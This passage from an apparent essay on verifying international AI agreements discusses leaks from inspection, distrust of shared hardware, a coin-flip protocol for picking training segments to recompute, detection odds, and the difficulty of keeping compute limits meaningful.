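Daley expects the fear of spying to reinforce itself. A government worried about spying provides less data, which leaves the other side less sure that the government is complying. Politicians who dislike the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks. Those checks require more access, which makes the government more worried about spying. As AI improves, both the fear and the demands can grow faster.

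In Coe and Vaynman's model, better analysis has two opposite effects. It makes a deal easier by letting a verifier catch cheating with less access, but harder by raising the military value of whatever access remains. Daley makes a good case that the second effect exists, but does not show that it is usually the larger one. Which effect is larger probably depends on what information leaves the site. A future system could learn a great deal from a year of power readings, but even a clever analyst could learn almost nothing from a "pass" on a randomly chosen segment beyond the result itself. Daley's warning therefore applies least to recomputation and zero-knowledge proofs, and most to simple sensors and counts, which are unfortunately the methods closest to being ready.

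Daley proposes a requirement he calls "filterability," which means that the inspected side should be able to check for itself what the other side collected, kept and passed on, instead of relying on a promise to ignore everything else. He mentions recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but considers it unproven that a whole inspection system could do the same against a hostile state.

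### Whose machine does the checking?

The secure facility and the taps contain computers, and each side will distrust those the other supplies. If the United States supplies the device that fingerprints Chinese traffic, China will suspect that it also sends out secrets, and if China supplies it, the United States will suspect that it doesn't record forbidden work. Neither can rule this out by taking the device apart, because a modern chip has billions of parts and a saboteur needs to change very few of them.

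Some designers therefore try to avoid using any processor that both sides must trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* describes a design whose shared parts include optical splitters, which contain no software and are much easier to inspect than processors. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* adds recomputation on several different machines. Each government could bring its own computer into the same sealed room, and a result would count only if the computers agreed. A hidden flaw in one machine would cause a disagreement unless the other had the same flaw.

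The two governments also have to choose the segments without trusting each other. The inspected side fears that the verifier will pick the most revealing ones, and the verifier fears being steered away from the incriminating ones. They can settle this with a digital coin flip. The American side picks a number, say 7,312, attaches a long random number and sends the fingerprint of the two. The Chinese side then announces its own number, 5,040. The Americans reveal theirs, and the fingerprint proves that they did not change it. The two picks add up to 12,352, so the governments subtract 10,000 and recompute segment 2,352. As long as one side chose at random, neither could have predicted the result.

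These arrangements reduce the problem but do not remove it. Guards still have to watch the room, and both sides must rule out hidden transmitters and wires that bypass the tap. Someone must also decide what happens when the two computers disagree.

### How much certainty is enough?

Other specialists are more hopeful than Daley. Drawing on the history of nuclear verification, Panda (2026) warns in *Trust, but P(verify)* against planning for the worst case and recommends starting the technical work even if an agreement seems unlikely. This advice is useful because no single check has to be perfect. If three independent checks each had a 60 percent chance of catching a violation, a cheater would escape all of them about 6 percent of the time. But the checks must be independent, and each one reveals information that a rival can combine with what the others reveal.

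*Verification for International AI Governance* similarly expects early research to reduce both the cost of a later agreement and the security worries about it. This is compatible with Daley's point that engineers cannot decide how much doubt a government should accept. In the example of the 10,000 segments, recomputing about 450 instead of 300 would raise the chance of catching the company from 95 to 99 percent. An engineer can say what the extra 150 would cost, but whether 95 percent is enough is a political question, as the choice between three and seven inspections was in 1963. Opponents of an agreement could also always describe another way to cheat.

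Daley notes that the discovery of a forbidden run comes too late to serve as a warning if the company has already trained and copied the model. A secure facility with 3 percent as many chips as the original site would need 100 days to recompute 3 percent of a 100-day run. It could avoid most of the delay by recomputing three of every 100 segments as soon as the company finished them, which would give an answer within a day or two.

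Keeping the limit up to date is harder. As training methods improve, a company can build a more dangerous model with the same amount of computing power. A model can also become more capable without new training if its owner runs it for longer on each problem. The limit could then stop serving its purpose even if the verifier could confirm that everyone was obeying it.

Both Daley and Panda want experts to work together before governments settle their positions, and Panda proposes an exchange of verification specialists. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods for monitoring nuclear tests before the 1996 treaty that banned them all. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, perhaps beginning with separate national exercises, to measure how well each method detects violations and how much confidential information it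 reveals.
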